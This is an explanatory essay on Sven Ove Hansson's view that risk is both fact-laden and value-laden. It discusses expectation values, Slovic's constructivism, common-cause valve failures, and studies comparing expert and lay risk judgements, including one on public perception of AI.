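# Sven Ove Hansson on whether risk is objective or subjective, fact or value

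## What do people disagree about when they ask whether risk is objective?

In everyday speech, a risk is a situation in which something bad may happen but need not. The research field of risk analysis grew up from the late 1960s as public worry about new technologies spread. Engineers, toxicologists, psychologists and others estimate how likely accidents and diseases are and how much harm they do, and managers and regulators use the estimates to decide which technologies to allow. These researchers have never agreed on what they are estimating. An engineer who puts a number on the risk of a nuclear reactor may be measuring something in the world, as a surveyor measures the height of a mountain, or the number may come from the concepts and concerns of the people who produced it.

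Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007, revised 2022). In *Risk: objective or subjective, facts or values* (2010), he called the disagreement over whether risk is objective perhaps the most fundamental divide in risk research, and he rejected both sides. Part of the difficulty is that people who argue about this often mean different things by "risk".

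### Five meanings of one word

Hansson distinguishes five common uses. In a conference talk, *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000), he illustrated each of them with a remark about smoking:

1. An unwanted event that may or may not occur. Lung cancer is one of the major risks for smokers.
2. The cause of such an event. Smoking is by far the most important health risk in industrialised countries.
3. The probability of such an event. The risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life is about 50%.
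4. The statistical expectation value of such events. The total risk from smoking is higher than the total risk from any other cause that risk analysts have studied.
5. The fact that someone decides with known probabilities. The probabilities of smoking-related diseases are so well known that the choice whether to smoke is a "decision under risk".

Several of these uses of "risk" can apply to the same case. Hansson (2005) points out in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* that if a person has a 10% probability of contracting lung cancer from smoking, we can use "risk" for the cancer, the smoking or the 10%. In his talk, he called trying to abolish all the uses but one a "futile form of linguistic imperialism", and added that most such attempts favour the expectation value.

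The expectation value of an unwanted event is its probability multiplied by a measure of its severity, commonly the number of deaths. Hansson gives the example of an operation that carries a 1% probability of an accident killing five people and a 2% probability of a different accident killing one. The sum is

0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 expected deaths.

The figure of 0.07 deaths is an average, meaning that a hundred such operations would cause seven deaths on average. Expectation values appeal to analysts because they can be added. An analyst can work out the expectation value of each type of accident that might happen in a power plant, add them to get a single figure for the whole plant, and compare that with the figure for a coal mine or a motorway. Hansson quotes a calculation from 1985 in which the worst reactor meltdown normally considered would kill 50,000 people, with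 a probability of one in a hundred million per reactor-year. That comes to 0.0005 deaths per reactor-year, only about 2% of the average health effects of reactor accidents. One of the things people disagree about is whether an accident that would kill 50,000 people should count for so little.

Mathematicians have calculated expectation values since the 17th century, but calling them "risk" is much more recent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry traces this usage to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975), which estimated the danger that American nuclear power plants posed to the public. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the study. His team defined risk, for technical purposes, as the frequency of an event multiplied by the magnitude of its consequences, and used car accidents as an example. Americans had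 about 15 million car accidents in 1971, and one in 300 was fatal, which makes about 50,000 deaths that year. In a population of 200 million, that is 0.00025 deaths per person per year, or one chance in 4,000.

The team could take the frequencies of car accidents from records, but no American commercial nuclear plant had yet had an accident with a significant release of radioactivity. The team therefore broke the imagined reactor accidents down into chains of smaller failures and combined the probabilities of those failures.

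Rasmussen's team knew that multiplying probability by harm loses information. An accident that kills one person once a year and an accident that kills 10,000 people once in 10,000 years both average one death a year, yet society generally reacts more strongly to the single large accident. The team suspected that people disregard the low probability and assume that anything possible is likely. They left it to "a broader segment of society" to judge whether nuclear power was acceptable. According to the regulator's own history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (undated), critics attacked the team's study so fiercely that the Commission disavowed the executive summary, and only a major reactor accident saved the work from irrelevance. Nevertheless, "risk" as the study used it, to mean the expectation value, is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines, and some risk analysts accept no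 other.

The last item on Hansson's list comes from decision theory, where a decision is made "under risk" when the person choosing knows the probabilities, as in a bet on a fair coin that wins $10 on heads and loses $5 on tails. When the probabilities are unknown or only partly known, the decision is made "under uncertainty". Hansson argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) that, strictly speaking, almost every real decision is made under uncertainty, since we hardly ever know the probabilities outside textbook examples. Treating a practical problem as a decision under risk is therefore a choice to simplify it. That choice is often sensible, but it matters when somebody presents the resulting figure as a plain measurement.

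### Two distinctions

The title of Hansson's 2010 paper contains two pairs of words, and they mark different distinctions.

Here, something is objective if it does not depend on anybody's mind, and subjective if it does. In everyday language, people tend to speak of risk as objective. Suppose a walker meets a grass snake and does not know whether it is poisonous. The walker is uncertain, but grass snakes have no poison, so there is no risk of poisoning, whatever the walker believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that, in everyday use, the relation between risk and uncertainty is partly like that between truth and belief.

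Probabilities make the question harder because there are two accounts of what a probability is. An objective probability is a feature of the world, either the frequency with which something happens or a propensity, which is a built-in tendency such as a fair coin's tendency to land heads half the time. A subjective probability is somebody's degree of belief. If a car model has been on the roads for years, an engineer can use accident statistics to work out how often its airbag fails, which gives at least an estimate of an objective probability. For a type of reactor that has never had a serious accident, there are no such statistics, so the number has to come largely from expert judgement. Because a report may list both numbers in the same column with nothing to distinguish them, Hansson insists on clearly separating probabilities that come from experts' estimates from those known through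 observed frequencies.

The second distinction, between fact and value, depends on what a statement is about. The claim that smoking shortens about half of all smokers' lives is about what is the case, while the claim that a death at forty is worse than a death at eighty is about what is good or bad.

The distinction between objective and subjective differs from the distinction between fact and value, though it is easy to equate facts with the objective and values with the subjective. Suppose a doctor is 10% confident that a certain patient will contract lung cancer. Her degree of belief is subjective, and a colleague with other experience might hold a different one. But whether the patient will get the disease is a matter of fact, and her 10% is not a judgement of how bad lung cancer is. Value judgements, in turn, may be objective. Some moral philosophers hold that certain things, such as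 the torture of a child, are bad regardless of what anyone thinks of them. One may reject this view, but it is not self-contradictory, as it would be if "value" simply meant "subjective".

People who debate risk do merge the distinction between objective and subjective with the distinction between fact and value, largely because of how they use the word "objective". Hermansson (2012), in *Defending the Conception of "Objective Risk"*, observes that they often take objectivity to mean analysis that is free of values, dispassionate and impartial. This usage can lead people to conclude wrongly that a risk estimate is merely somebody's opinion because it contains a value judgement, or that no values went into it because it rests on solid failure statistics.

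### Physical quantity or social construction

On the objectivist view, physical facts alone determine what the risk is. The version that dominates technical risk analysis treats both factors in the expectation value, probability and severity, as objective. As Hansson describes it, the analyst reads the probabilities as frequencies or propensities and measures severity by some objective quantity, such as the number of deaths. The result is called "objective risk". Researchers who study what they call risk perception then ask the public how serious various hazards are, label the answers "subjective risk", and compare them with the calculated values. The comparison rests on the assumption that there is a risk level that the calculation can find and people may misjudge.

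The view that risk is objective has much in its favour. People do get dangers wrong, and a public that fears small hazards and ignores large ones will spend money where it saves few lives. A theory on which nobody could be mistaken about a risk would be hard to take seriously. In *Against Beck*, Campbell and Currie (2006) defended risk analysis in this way against the sociologist Ulrich Beck, whom they accused of trying, and failing, to equate risk with the perception of risk. The Swedish philosopher Johannes Persson took a practical approach in *Objektiva risker?* (2003). Societies make joint efforts to change the risks they face, and he held that a useful understanding of risk must start by accepting that the part of it that lies in the objects is real.

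Hansson defines the subjectivist view as the claim that risk is a social construction independent of physical facts. The best-known similar view is that of Paul Slovic, an American psychologist at Decision Research, a research institute in Oregon. In *The Risk Game* (undated), Slovic writes that human beings invented the concept of risk to help them understand and cope with the dangers and uncertainties of life. He says that "danger is real, but risk is socially constructed", and that there is no such thing as "real risk" or "objective risk". He took the same position in *The Psychology of Risk* (2010).

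Slovic mainly argues that every stage of a risk assessment requires judgement, including which harms to count, how to estimate people's exposure to them, and which theoretical model to use. Even when everyone agrees to count deaths, somebody has to decide what to divide them by. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mines became much less risky as measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly riskier as measured by accidental deaths per employee. Slovic thinks that a government which needs a given amount of coal might reasonably prefer the first measure and a union leader the second. Both can cite correct statistics, and the number of deaths doesn't determine which measure of "the risk" is right. Simply counting deaths also involves a choice, since it gives the same weight to the old and the young, and to people who freely took up a dangerous activity and people who had no say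 in it.

He also borrows a comparison from the philosophers Dean and Thompson. For the traditional analyst, probability and consequences make something a risk, and whether people chose it or share it fairly is a secondary feature, like the colour of an eye. Slovic thinks risk is more like a game. Many games have opponents, time limits or ways of winning, but none of these features belongs to every game. Similarly, he holds that no single attribute, including probability, is essential to risk.

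Slovic does not deny that reactors can melt or that chemicals can cause cancer. He calls such physical facts "danger" and uses "risk" for what people make of them. He claims that risk does not exist independently of minds and cultures, which is weaker than claiming that it is independent of physical facts. A map, for example, depends on both its makers' conventions and the coastline. So it is doubtful that Slovic holds the view Hansson attributes to the subjectivist side, at least in its pure form. Some of his opponents could accept a version of his slogan. In a 2025 podcast from the University of Stavanger, a speaker on risk science argued that calling risk a social construction is uncontroversial if "risk" means the results of a risk assessment. An analyst who puts the likelihood of a fatal accident below 1% is making a judgement, even if it rests on good knowledge.

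People can still disagree about what a ranking of risks expresses. Suppose a woman ranks nuclear power as a greater risk than driving, although driving has the higher expected number of deaths. If she was estimating deaths per year, she made a mistake that statistics can correct. But she may have been judging how serious the two dangers are overall, giving weight to who runs the risk and whether they agreed to it, and in that case the expected deaths do not show that she is wrong. Psychologists in the 1970s often understood "subjective risk" as an estimate of objective risk. Later psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, tend to mean a person's overall assessment of a danger. Hansson therefore considers "risk perception" a misleading name, since the researchers record attitudes and expectations. An objectivist can say the woman is mistaken only if her ranking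 was an estimate of deaths. Slovic considers the choice between such readings "an exercise in power", because whoever defines risk largely determines which option will be judged safest.

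## Why does Hansson say that risk is both fact and value?

In his 2010 paper, Hansson rejects both the objectivist and subjectivist views because he regards them as failed attempts to rid a complex concept of much of its complexity. In his view, risk is both fact-laden (it depends on how the world is) and value-laden (it depends on what people hold to be good or bad). It also has objective and subjective components. He thinks the real challenge is to identify the factual and evaluative components of statements about risk and understand how they combine.

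Hansson holds that values already enter when we call something a risk or say how serious it is, and that the facts can make a statement about risk false. Most people on either side could accept a weaker claim, that both facts and values matter in dealing with risk. An objectivist can agree that we need values to decide what to do about a risk once we know how large it is, and a subjectivist can agree that facts influence what people worry about. Hansson's 2004 and 2005 papers and his encyclopedia entry give examples that support his stronger claim.

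### What the facts contribute

The simplest example against the subjectivist view is the grass snake in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. If risk were independent of physical facts, a walker could create a risk of poisoning just by worrying about a harmless snake, and learning about snakes could not show that the risk had never existed.

A risk can also exist without anybody worrying about it. Builders in Sweden and elsewhere used asbestos for years before anyone discovered that it causes cancer. Persson quotes the researchers Åsa Boholm and Celio Ferreira, who conclude that the risk to building workers existed long before anyone identified it. He also recalls the physician Max von Pettenkofer, who refused to believe that bacteria cause disease and drank a test tube of cholera bacteria in public to prove his point. Pettenkofer stayed healthy and boasted about it for the rest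 of his life, but he had still taken a large risk, despite his confidence and luck.

Slovic could reply that these are examples of what he calls danger, not risk. But once he grants that people's judgements of danger can be wrong, he has largely abandoned the view that Hansson attacks, that risk has nothing to do with physical facts.

The snake example has a weakness, though. If the walker picks the snake up without knowing what it is, a friend might well call this risky, even after learning that the snake was harmless. In this sense, risk depends on what the walker knew at the time. Hansson's 2005 account of risk gives some support to this way of speaking. He points out that we have no reason to speak of a "risk" of explosion if we know for certain that a factory will explode, or that it will not. Knowledge about risk is therefore "knowledge about the unknown". What is unknown depends on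 the people judging the risk, which is one way to understand his claim that risk has subjective components. The two examples are consistent if a risk requires both that we do not know the outcome and that something in the world can cause the harm, as explosives in the factory could but a harmless snake could not.

### What the values contribute

Hansson uses the example of rain to argue against the objectivist. A tourist who hopes for a sunny week speaks of the "risk" of rain, while a farmer whose crops need water speaks of the "chance" of rain. The clouds and the probability are the same for both, but the two people want different things. We could not work out which word to use from a complete physical description of the weather.

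An objectivist can answer that the tourist's wish for sunshine is also a fact, which a psychologist could confirm with a questionnaire. "Rain is a risk for the tourist" would then be a factual statement about the rain and the tourist, and the speaker need not share the tourist's preferences. This answer works less well for risks to the public. When a regulator lists the risks of a chemical plant, someone has to decide that cancer belongs on the list and whether an ugly view does too, because the list doesn't simply record everything the neighbours dislike.

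Values also affect how large a risk appears. An analyst needs a measure of severity to calculate an expectation value, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that different measures of severity give different measures of risk. Suppose one hazard will kill ten people who each have eight years left to live, and another will kill two people who each have sixty years left. The first hazard is five times as large if we count deaths, but the second is larger if we count lost years of life, at 120 against 80. The facts about who will die do not determine which we should count. Persson makes the same point about a table of "real" risks used by the Swedish Rescue Services Agency, which counted a sudden death from a meteorite the same as a death from smoking after a long illness.

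He warns against concluding too much from it. The psychologist Berndt Brehmer had argued that expected deaths per year is no more objective than any other measure of risk, and that whether it is a good measure depends on what the decision-maker wants to achieve. Persson thinks Brehmer conflates two questions. Which measure is most useful depends on our purposes, but each measure may still describe something objective. There would then be many objective risks, and they would sometimes conflict. This is a good reply, but an objectivist who adopts it can no longer speak of *the* objective risk, and researchers who compare public opinion with "objective risk" have to assume there is only one.

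Even when everyone agrees on a measure of severity, the analyst still has to combine it with probability. Hansson compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people will die with a 1 in 10 chance that 10 people will die. Both have an expectation value of one death, but he argues that there may be moral reasons to regard one as more serious. Supporters of a precautionary approach give extra priority to preventing large but improbable accidents, and an accident that kills 1,000 people might destroy a whole town. Others might argue that the smaller accident is worse because it is a hundred times more likely that anyone will die. One could also reject both arguments and hold that only the expected number of deaths matters. That is a respectable moral view, but defining "risk" as the expectation value does not establish it.

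Hansson concedes to objectivists that expectation values can measure the size of a risk, provided we remember that deciding whether to accept the risk requires knowing more than its size, such as who benefits from it. But values also affect the measured size, because it depends on whether we choose to count deaths or years of life lost. An objectivist therefore cannot use Hansson's concession to argue that the size of a risk is purely factual and only its acceptability involves values.

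### Judgement inside the probabilities

Probability may look like the purely factual half of the calculation. Hansson shows how much judgement it can require with an example of two safety valves. Suppose that an accident will happen if both valves fail, and that experience shows that a valve of this type has a 1 in 500 probability of failing in any one year. If the failures are independent, the probability that both valves fail in the same year is

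1/500 × 1/500 = 1/250,000.

(Hansson's paper misprints this as 1 in 25,000.) But bad maintenance may damage both valves, and both may fail at high temperatures. If one in ten of each valve's failures has a shared cause that disables both, the probability of a shared failure is 1/10 × 1/500, or 1 in 5,000. Adding the rare years in which both valves fail for separate reasons brings the total to about 1 in 4,900, about fifty times the original result. Even if only one failure in a hundred has a shared cause, the probability is about six times the original result. If every failure has a shared cause, it is 1 in 500.

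The failure rate of a single valve is compatible with all these answers. Engineers can study how valves fail together, but Hansson considers it impossible in practice to identify every such dependency. No one can list every chain of events that might lead to a major reactor accident, either. He thinks analysing such chains is a good way to find a system's weak points, but not a way to determine the total level of risk.

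Estimating how often two valves fail together is a judgement about facts. An analyst can get it wrong without having bad values, so the valve example shows only that the factual part of a risk estimate has a subjective component. Hansson used a different example in 2004 to show that values affect this part too. He imagines that, while looking for mislaid ammunition, he opens a revolver, checks it carefully and concludes that it is empty. He may then say that he knows it is unloaded. But if somebody points the revolver at his head and asks whether they may pull the trigger, he can reasonably say no and start talking about probabilities again. His evidence is the same, but the stakes are higher. An engineer who leaves shared failures out of a calculation makes a similar decision, which may be sensible for a coffee machine but reckless for a chemical plant.

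Bayesian decision theorists can avoid this conclusion. In their ideal, a rational person gives every statement about the world a probability and never fully believes any. Such a person could give a tiny probability to a revolver being loaded from the start and consider the stakes only when deciding what to do. Hansson replies that human beings cannot keep so many possibilities open at once. Engineers who design a new product typically question some parts at a time and take the reliability of the others for granted. This reply rests on the limits of human thinking, so it does not show that probability itself is value-laden, but it does apply to any risk assessment that people carry out.

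Hansson coined the name "tuxedo syndrome" for the habit of treating decisions about technology like bets at a roulette table. If the wheel is fair, a gambler can calculate the probability of every outcome. An explorer entering an unknown jungle knows that there are tigers and poisonous snakes but can only guess how likely they are to attack, and there may be dangerous species that nobody has discovered. Hansson thinks that decisions about new technologies are more like the explorer's. Analysts who treat them like roulette may wrongly believe that they know what the risks are and how large they are. He therefore suggests that it may be a good idea to install sprinklers in a plant even if the risk estimates make them look uneconomical, because a fire may start in a way that nobody included in the calculation.

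People can also take unknown dangers too seriously. In 1969, *Nature* printed a letter warning that polywater, a supposed polymer of water, might grow at the expense of ordinary water and destroy all life on earth. Polywater turned out not to exist, and if scientists had heeded the warning, they might never have found that out. Yet Hansson thinks it could be rational to oppose releasing a genetically altered earthworm that would replace the common one, even after biologists had answered every specific worry. To judge such cases, he suggests asking whether one option is more uncertain than the other, whether the phenomenon is new, whether its effects are limited in space and time, and whether it would disturb a complex system in balance, such as an ecosystem. These are largely factual questions, but he offers them only as informal support for intuitive judgement and says no exact mathematical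 method can solve the problem.

### Is there a risk behind the descriptions?

Hermansson grants that we can describe every risk in several ways and that risks involve value judgements and emotions, but she argues that we should not abandon the ideal of objectivity. She draws on feminist epistemology, which offers a more context-bound interpretation of objectivity. Hansson can accept this. He denies that physical facts alone determine what the risk is, but he can still expect analysts to be fair and to respond to evidence.

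Another approach is to separate risk itself from people's descriptions of it. The American sociologist Eugene Rosa defined risk as a situation or event in which something of human value is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. On this definition, a risk can exist even if nobody knows about it. In *On risk defined as an event where the outcome is uncertain*, Aven and Renn (2009) objected that if risk is a state of the world, we cannot call it high or low. They proposed defining risk as uncertainty about, and severity of, an activity's consequences for something that humans value. Rosa responded, and in *Response to Professor Eugene Rosa's viewpoint to our paper*, Aven and Renn (2010) conceded that his separation of what exists from what we know is attractive, but maintained that it leads to difficulties that their definition avoids. In *On how to conceptualise and describe risk*, Aven (2011)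 distinguished risk as a concept from risk as a quantity in a model, and both of these from descriptions of risk.

Researchers still use this distinction. In the 2025 University of Stavanger podcast, Terje Aven accepted that risk assessments are social constructions but said that the concept of risk need not be one. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, a study of how researchers test hiring software for bias. They treat risk as existing objectively, but any measurement of it as "inter-subjective at best", meaning it rests on agreement between assessors.

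In his 2010 paper, Hansson writes that risk is value-laden, but also that the evaluative components are in statements about risk, which leaves his claim ambiguous. If he means that only the statements are value-laden, he and Aven largely agree. If he means that risk itself is, the asbestos seems to count against him, since it was in the walls whatever anyone thought of it. But Rosa's definition and Aven and Renn's both refer to something that humans value. If nobody valued life or health, asbestos would still cause tumours, but by these definitions it would not be a risk. Even the more objective accounts of risk in this debate are therefore compatible with Hansson's thesis.

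An objection from the opposite side appeals to ordinary language. Rosa treated "risk" and "danger" as near synonyms, but people sometimes use them differently. We may call a loose boulder above a path a danger even when nobody is near it. To call it a risk, on this argument, we have to think of someone who acts without being certain of the outcome, such as a hiker deciding whether to pass below. Risks would then be real only from the point of view of such agents.

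Asbestos is a problem for this argument, since it is natural to say that the builders were at risk even though they weighed no chances. Even if risks depend on minds, people can still be wrong about them. Money, for example, exists only because people treat certain things as money, but a man who thinks he has a thousand kronor in the bank may be mistaken. Hansson could accept that risks depend on minds, as long as they also depend on physical facts.

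Persson (2002), in *De förbisedda objektsaspekterna av risk* ("The Neglected Object Aspects of Risk"), comes close to doing what Hansson asks for. He distinguishes three aspects of a risk. The first is an object, such as a Baltic salmon, whose fat often contains the poison TCDD. The second is a disposition, which is what the object can do to somebody exposed to it, in this case cause cancer after years of small doses. The third is the value the person places on the outcome.

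All three aspects matter. A well-fed, sluggish crocodile on a beach is still a source of risk, but not always a risk to the people nearby. Persson also imagines an old woman who lives where the Chernobyl accident will raise the rate of cancer. She does not see the accident as a risk to herself, because she expects to die of natural causes before any cancer develops, but she would not move closer to the plant. Persson complains that researchers concentrate on probabilities and bad outcomes and neglect the objects. Hansson can accept this as well, and it would make his position more precise, since "fact-laden" is a vague term for what the salmon and the dioxin contribute.

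### Can we take the components apart?

A more difficult objection is that facts and values may be too entangled for anyone to identify them separately. They are easy to separate in some concepts, such as body mass index, which is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. Doctors typically regard an index above 25 as unhealthy, but someone who disagrees can still calculate the index correctly.

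Courage seems to be different. In the 1970s and 1980s, the philosophers John McDowell and Bernard Williams introduced the idea of "thick" concepts, such as courage and cruelty, which both describe and evaluate. They argued that we cannot split such a concept into a neutral description and a judgement of good or bad. Someone who did not see what is admirable about courage would not know how to apply the word to new cases, such as a soldier who refuses an order.

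Risk may be a thick concept too. Suppose we want to know whether it is safer to drive or fly between two cities, and the statistics show that serious harm is less likely when flying. Then we learn that many of the single-car crashes were suicides. It seems wrong to count these as evidence that the road is unsafe, and leaving them out lowers the estimated risk of driving. The injuries in a suicide and an accident may be identical, but we exclude the suicides because of what we think a comparison of safety is for.

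This objection is compatible with Hansson's main thesis. He calls risk "an essentially value-laden concept", and a thick concept is by definition both factual and evaluative. The objection also does not imply that risk is merely subjective, since McDowell and others who defend thick concepts believe that there are objective moral truths. It does count against trying to identify risk's components if the aim is to subtract the values and be left with a neutral quantity that deserves the name "risk".

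A more modest programme could survive, in which an analyst lists the choices behind a figure, changes one of them and recalculates. An example from Wilson and colleagues shows how this might work. By a traditional legal threshold, a hiring procedure is unfair if it selects any group at less than 80% of the rate of the group it selects most often. They compare two cases in which the expected ratio is 85%. In one of them the ratio varies more, and the probability that it falls below 80% is over 60% greater. How much the ratio varies is a factual question. The threshold comes from precedent, and Wilson and colleagues know of no evidence that 80% marks unfairness better than 70% or 90% would. Someone who prefers 90% can recalculate the probability from the same data.

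A defender of thick concepts can answer that this is easy only because someone has already decided to measure unfairness by selection rates. There is no complete list of such decisions, and noticing which of them matter takes some understanding of why unfairness or an early death is bad. This seems right, and it means that analysts cannot identify the components of a risk statement mechanically. But Hansson only needs them to be able to find the value judgements that make a difference in a particular case, and sometimes they can, as Slovic did with the American coal mines.

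## Should experts decide which risks are acceptable?

In his talk on the myths of risk, Hansson listed seven myths, the fourth being that experts rather than laypeople should decide which risks society accepts. A toxicologist knows more than most people about what a chemical does to the liver, and a reactor engineer knows more about how pumps fail. But Hansson thinks the public is not necessarily irrational when it disagrees with such experts, because it is often asking a different question from the one they have answered, and experts sometimes get their own question wrong.

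### The size of a risk and the act of risking

"Risk" can be a noun or a verb, and Hansson traces much of the disagreement to this difference. Analysts treat a risk as a thing with a size, which they usually measure by its expectation value. Members of the public often care more about the act of risking something, which may be somebody else's life. In the debate over nuclear energy, supporters stressed how small the risks were, while opponents questioned the act of risking an improbable but calamitous accident, an objection that a more precise estimate does not answer.

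In his 2004 paper, Hansson imagines a serious gas leak in the machine room of a chemical factory. Only one person at hand can repair it. If the manager sends him in immediately, he has a 0.9 probability of dying in an explosion just after he finishes the job. The manager can instead release the gas outside, where each of 10,000 people nearby will have a 0.001 probability of dying from it. The expected deaths are

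1 × 0.9 = 0.9 if the repairman goes in, and

10,000 × 0.001 = 10 if the manager releases the gas.

Sending the repairman in minimises expected deaths. Hansson admits that it is also a fairly safe way to minimise actual deaths. If the neighbours' chances are independent, the probability that the gas kills nobody is only about 1 in 22,000. Yet he argues that a rational manager may refuse to send the man in, because doing so would be unfair to a single individual and infringe his rights.

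Many people would disagree with that manager, because releasing the gas would kill about nine more people on average and the neighbours have not agreed to the risk either. But Hansson only needs to show that refusing to send the repairman in is not an error of reasoning. If the repairman understood the danger and volunteered, the expected deaths would still be 0.9 from sending him in and 10 from releasing the gas, but much of the objection to sending him would disappear. This supports Hansson, because a manager can care whether the man volunteered without miscalculating anything.

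Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and asks when something else overrides it. He does not let people veto every risk that others impose on them, since then nobody could drive a car. Nor does he think a risk is acceptable just because total benefits exceed total risks. By that standard, a polluting factory could be acceptable because it enriches Sweden as a whole, even if its neighbours bear the entire health risk and receive little of the money. But we cannot require every single risk to benefit the person exposed to it, because a pedestrian in Stockholm gains nothing from a stranger's car journey.

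Hansson's solution is to look at whole systems of risk-taking. Drivers endanger one another, and all of them gain from being allowed to drive. People also exchange different risks. For example, a woman may live near a factory whose product she never uses, while strangers live near the factory that makes what she does use. Hansson proposes that we may expose a person to a risk only if the exposure is part of a social system that works to her advantage. He adds that the system must be equitable, because otherwise a protected upper class could leave all the dangerous jobs to workers who are only slightly better off than they would be outside society. He calls this a preliminary proposal, and it leaves open what a fair share is, a question on which toxicologists have no special knowledge.

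To make such questions practical, Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, asks who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who decides about it. He had developed these three roles earlier with Hermansson. A mountaineer who climbs alone for pleasure has all three, while the factory's neighbours may be exposed without having any say. The analyst looks for ethically problematic combinations of roles and examines how risks and benefits are distributed. Hansson means this to supplement traditional risk analysis.

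Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) apply the three roles to self-driving taxis. The developer's decisions put both passengers and pedestrians at risk. But the passengers chose to ride and get a journey in return, while the pedestrians cannot keep the cars off their streets, short of campaigning for a ban. Even if the accident statistics were the same for both groups, the pedestrians would have a complaint that the passengers lack.

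### When the experts may be wrong

Even someone who cares only about the size of a risk has a reason to question the experts' figure. Hansson imagines that experts have studied a new micro-organism developed for medical treatment and concluded that the probability of it mutating and becoming virulent is 1 in 100,000,000. For the people deciding whether to allow it, the crucial question may be how certain that conclusion is, not whether a risk of that size is acceptable.

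Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the experts have overlooked something important, and that if they have, the probability of a dangerous mutation is 1 in 1,000. The total probability is then

0.999 × 1/100,000,000 + 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/1,000,000.

This is about a hundred times the experts' figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that they are wrong. The possibility that their figure is too high cannot offset this, since the true probability cannot be below zero. So Hansson has good reason to say that, for a non-expert, the experts' fallibility may be "a dominant part of the risk".

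Experts overestimate how much they know. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment in which students saw a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start. One group's diagram left out mischief and problems with the ignition and starting system. Students who saw the full diagram assigned 8% of failures to "all other problems". Those who saw the shortened one should have raised that figure to about 47%, but they only doubled it. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to what was missing.

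The three psychologists also cite Hynes and Vanmarcke, who asked seven internationally known engineers how high an embankment would have to be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. All seven ranges missed it, which would happen only once in 128 times if the engineers had judged their own accuracy correctly and independently. After the deadly collapse of the Teton Dam in Idaho in 1976, a congressional committee blamed engineers who had been certain that they had solved the problems that arose during construction.

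The cases of a few engineers and mechanics don't show how often official risk estimates are wrong, though, and anybody can use the fallibility of experts to dismiss a finding they dislike. Distrust can also be dangerous, as when parents refuse a vaccine because its makers may have made a mistake and so leave their child exposed to the disease. Levy and Savulescu (2020), in *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic*, argue that non-experts should defer to experts on settled science, such as climate science and the efficacy of vaccines, because many different kinds of people have investigated these questions many times. One committee's estimate for a new micro-organism has not had that scrutiny.

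Hansson can accept this, because he claims only that rationality does not require us to treat experts as infallible. The minister may know far less biology than the committee and still be right to want a second opinion. Moller (2009), in *Should we follow the experts' advice*, argues against a stronger claim, that the public should follow experts who recommend an activity whenever those experts know its risk best.

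### What the comparisons found

Researchers have often asked experts and laypeople to rate the same dangers. In *Rating the Risks*, from around 1980, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared how four groups rated the risks of 30 activities and technologies. The groups were members of the League of Women Voters (an American civic organisation), students, members of the Active Club, and 15 experts. Participants gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others in proportion. The League members and students rated nuclear power as the greatest risk, while the Active Club put it eighth. The experts considered nuclear power, police work and mountain climbing much less risky than the laypeople did, but thought X-rays, surgery and swimming were riskier.

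The researchers found estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the activities. The experts' risk ratings followed these estimates so closely, with a correlation of 0.92, that the researchers concluded that the experts took "risk" to mean annual deaths. For the lay groups, the correlations were between 0.50 and 0.62. Laypeople also seemed to consider how much they dreaded a danger, how likely a mishap was to be fatal and how many people might die in a disastrous year. The experts described nuclear power much as laypeople did, as involuntary, dreaded and potentially catastrophic, but they did not let this affect their ratings of its risk.

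This fits Hansson's view that the two sides are often answering different questions, but the laypeople's views also rested on factual estimates. Almost 40% of them expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year was disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. The *Reactor Safety Study* had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths. That figure excludes later deaths, and the 1985 calculation Hansson quotes allowed for 50,000 deaths in a meltdown. So an estimate of 10,000 was not absurd, though some of the higher ones probably were.

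Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed nine studies comparing experts with laypeople and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had methodological weaknesses. In the more recent ones, the experts and laypeople also differed in social and demographic characteristics known to be associated with differences in risk judgements.

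The following year, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, noted that only one previous study had tested whether experts judged the size of risks more accurately than lay people, and that it relied on the same 15 experts. They compared insurance underwriters with university students and found that both groups were quite good at ranking lethal events by likelihood. This is a reason to doubt that experts are better than other people at judging risk in general, though it does not suggest that students know as much about toxicology as toxicologists do.

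Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, made a similar comparison for artificial intelligence. They surveyed 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public. Each participant rated 15 of 71 short scenarios, such as AI running companies or driving cars independently within ten years. The average risk rating, on a scale from −100 to +100, was 19 among the experts and 35 among the public. The average benefit rating was 15 among the experts and −5 among the public.

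The researchers then calculated how strongly people's ratings of risk and benefit predicted whether they saw AI as good or bad overall. Perceived risk had a weight of −0.195 for the experts and −0.361 for the public, while perceived benefit had weights of 0.623 and 0.703. Benefits therefore counted about three times as much as risks for the experts and about twice as much for the public. Judging by the published standard errors, a gap this large between the two risk weights would arise by chance about once in eighty such surveys.

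We cannot tell from these weights who is right. How much a possible harm should count against a possible benefit is a question of value, and knowing how to build an AI system does not answer it. The two groups may not even disagree about the risks, because the researchers asked people about the risk to themselves. For the scenario that AI threatens "my professional future", the average risk rating was −13 among experts and +15 among the public, and both groups may have been right about their own jobs.

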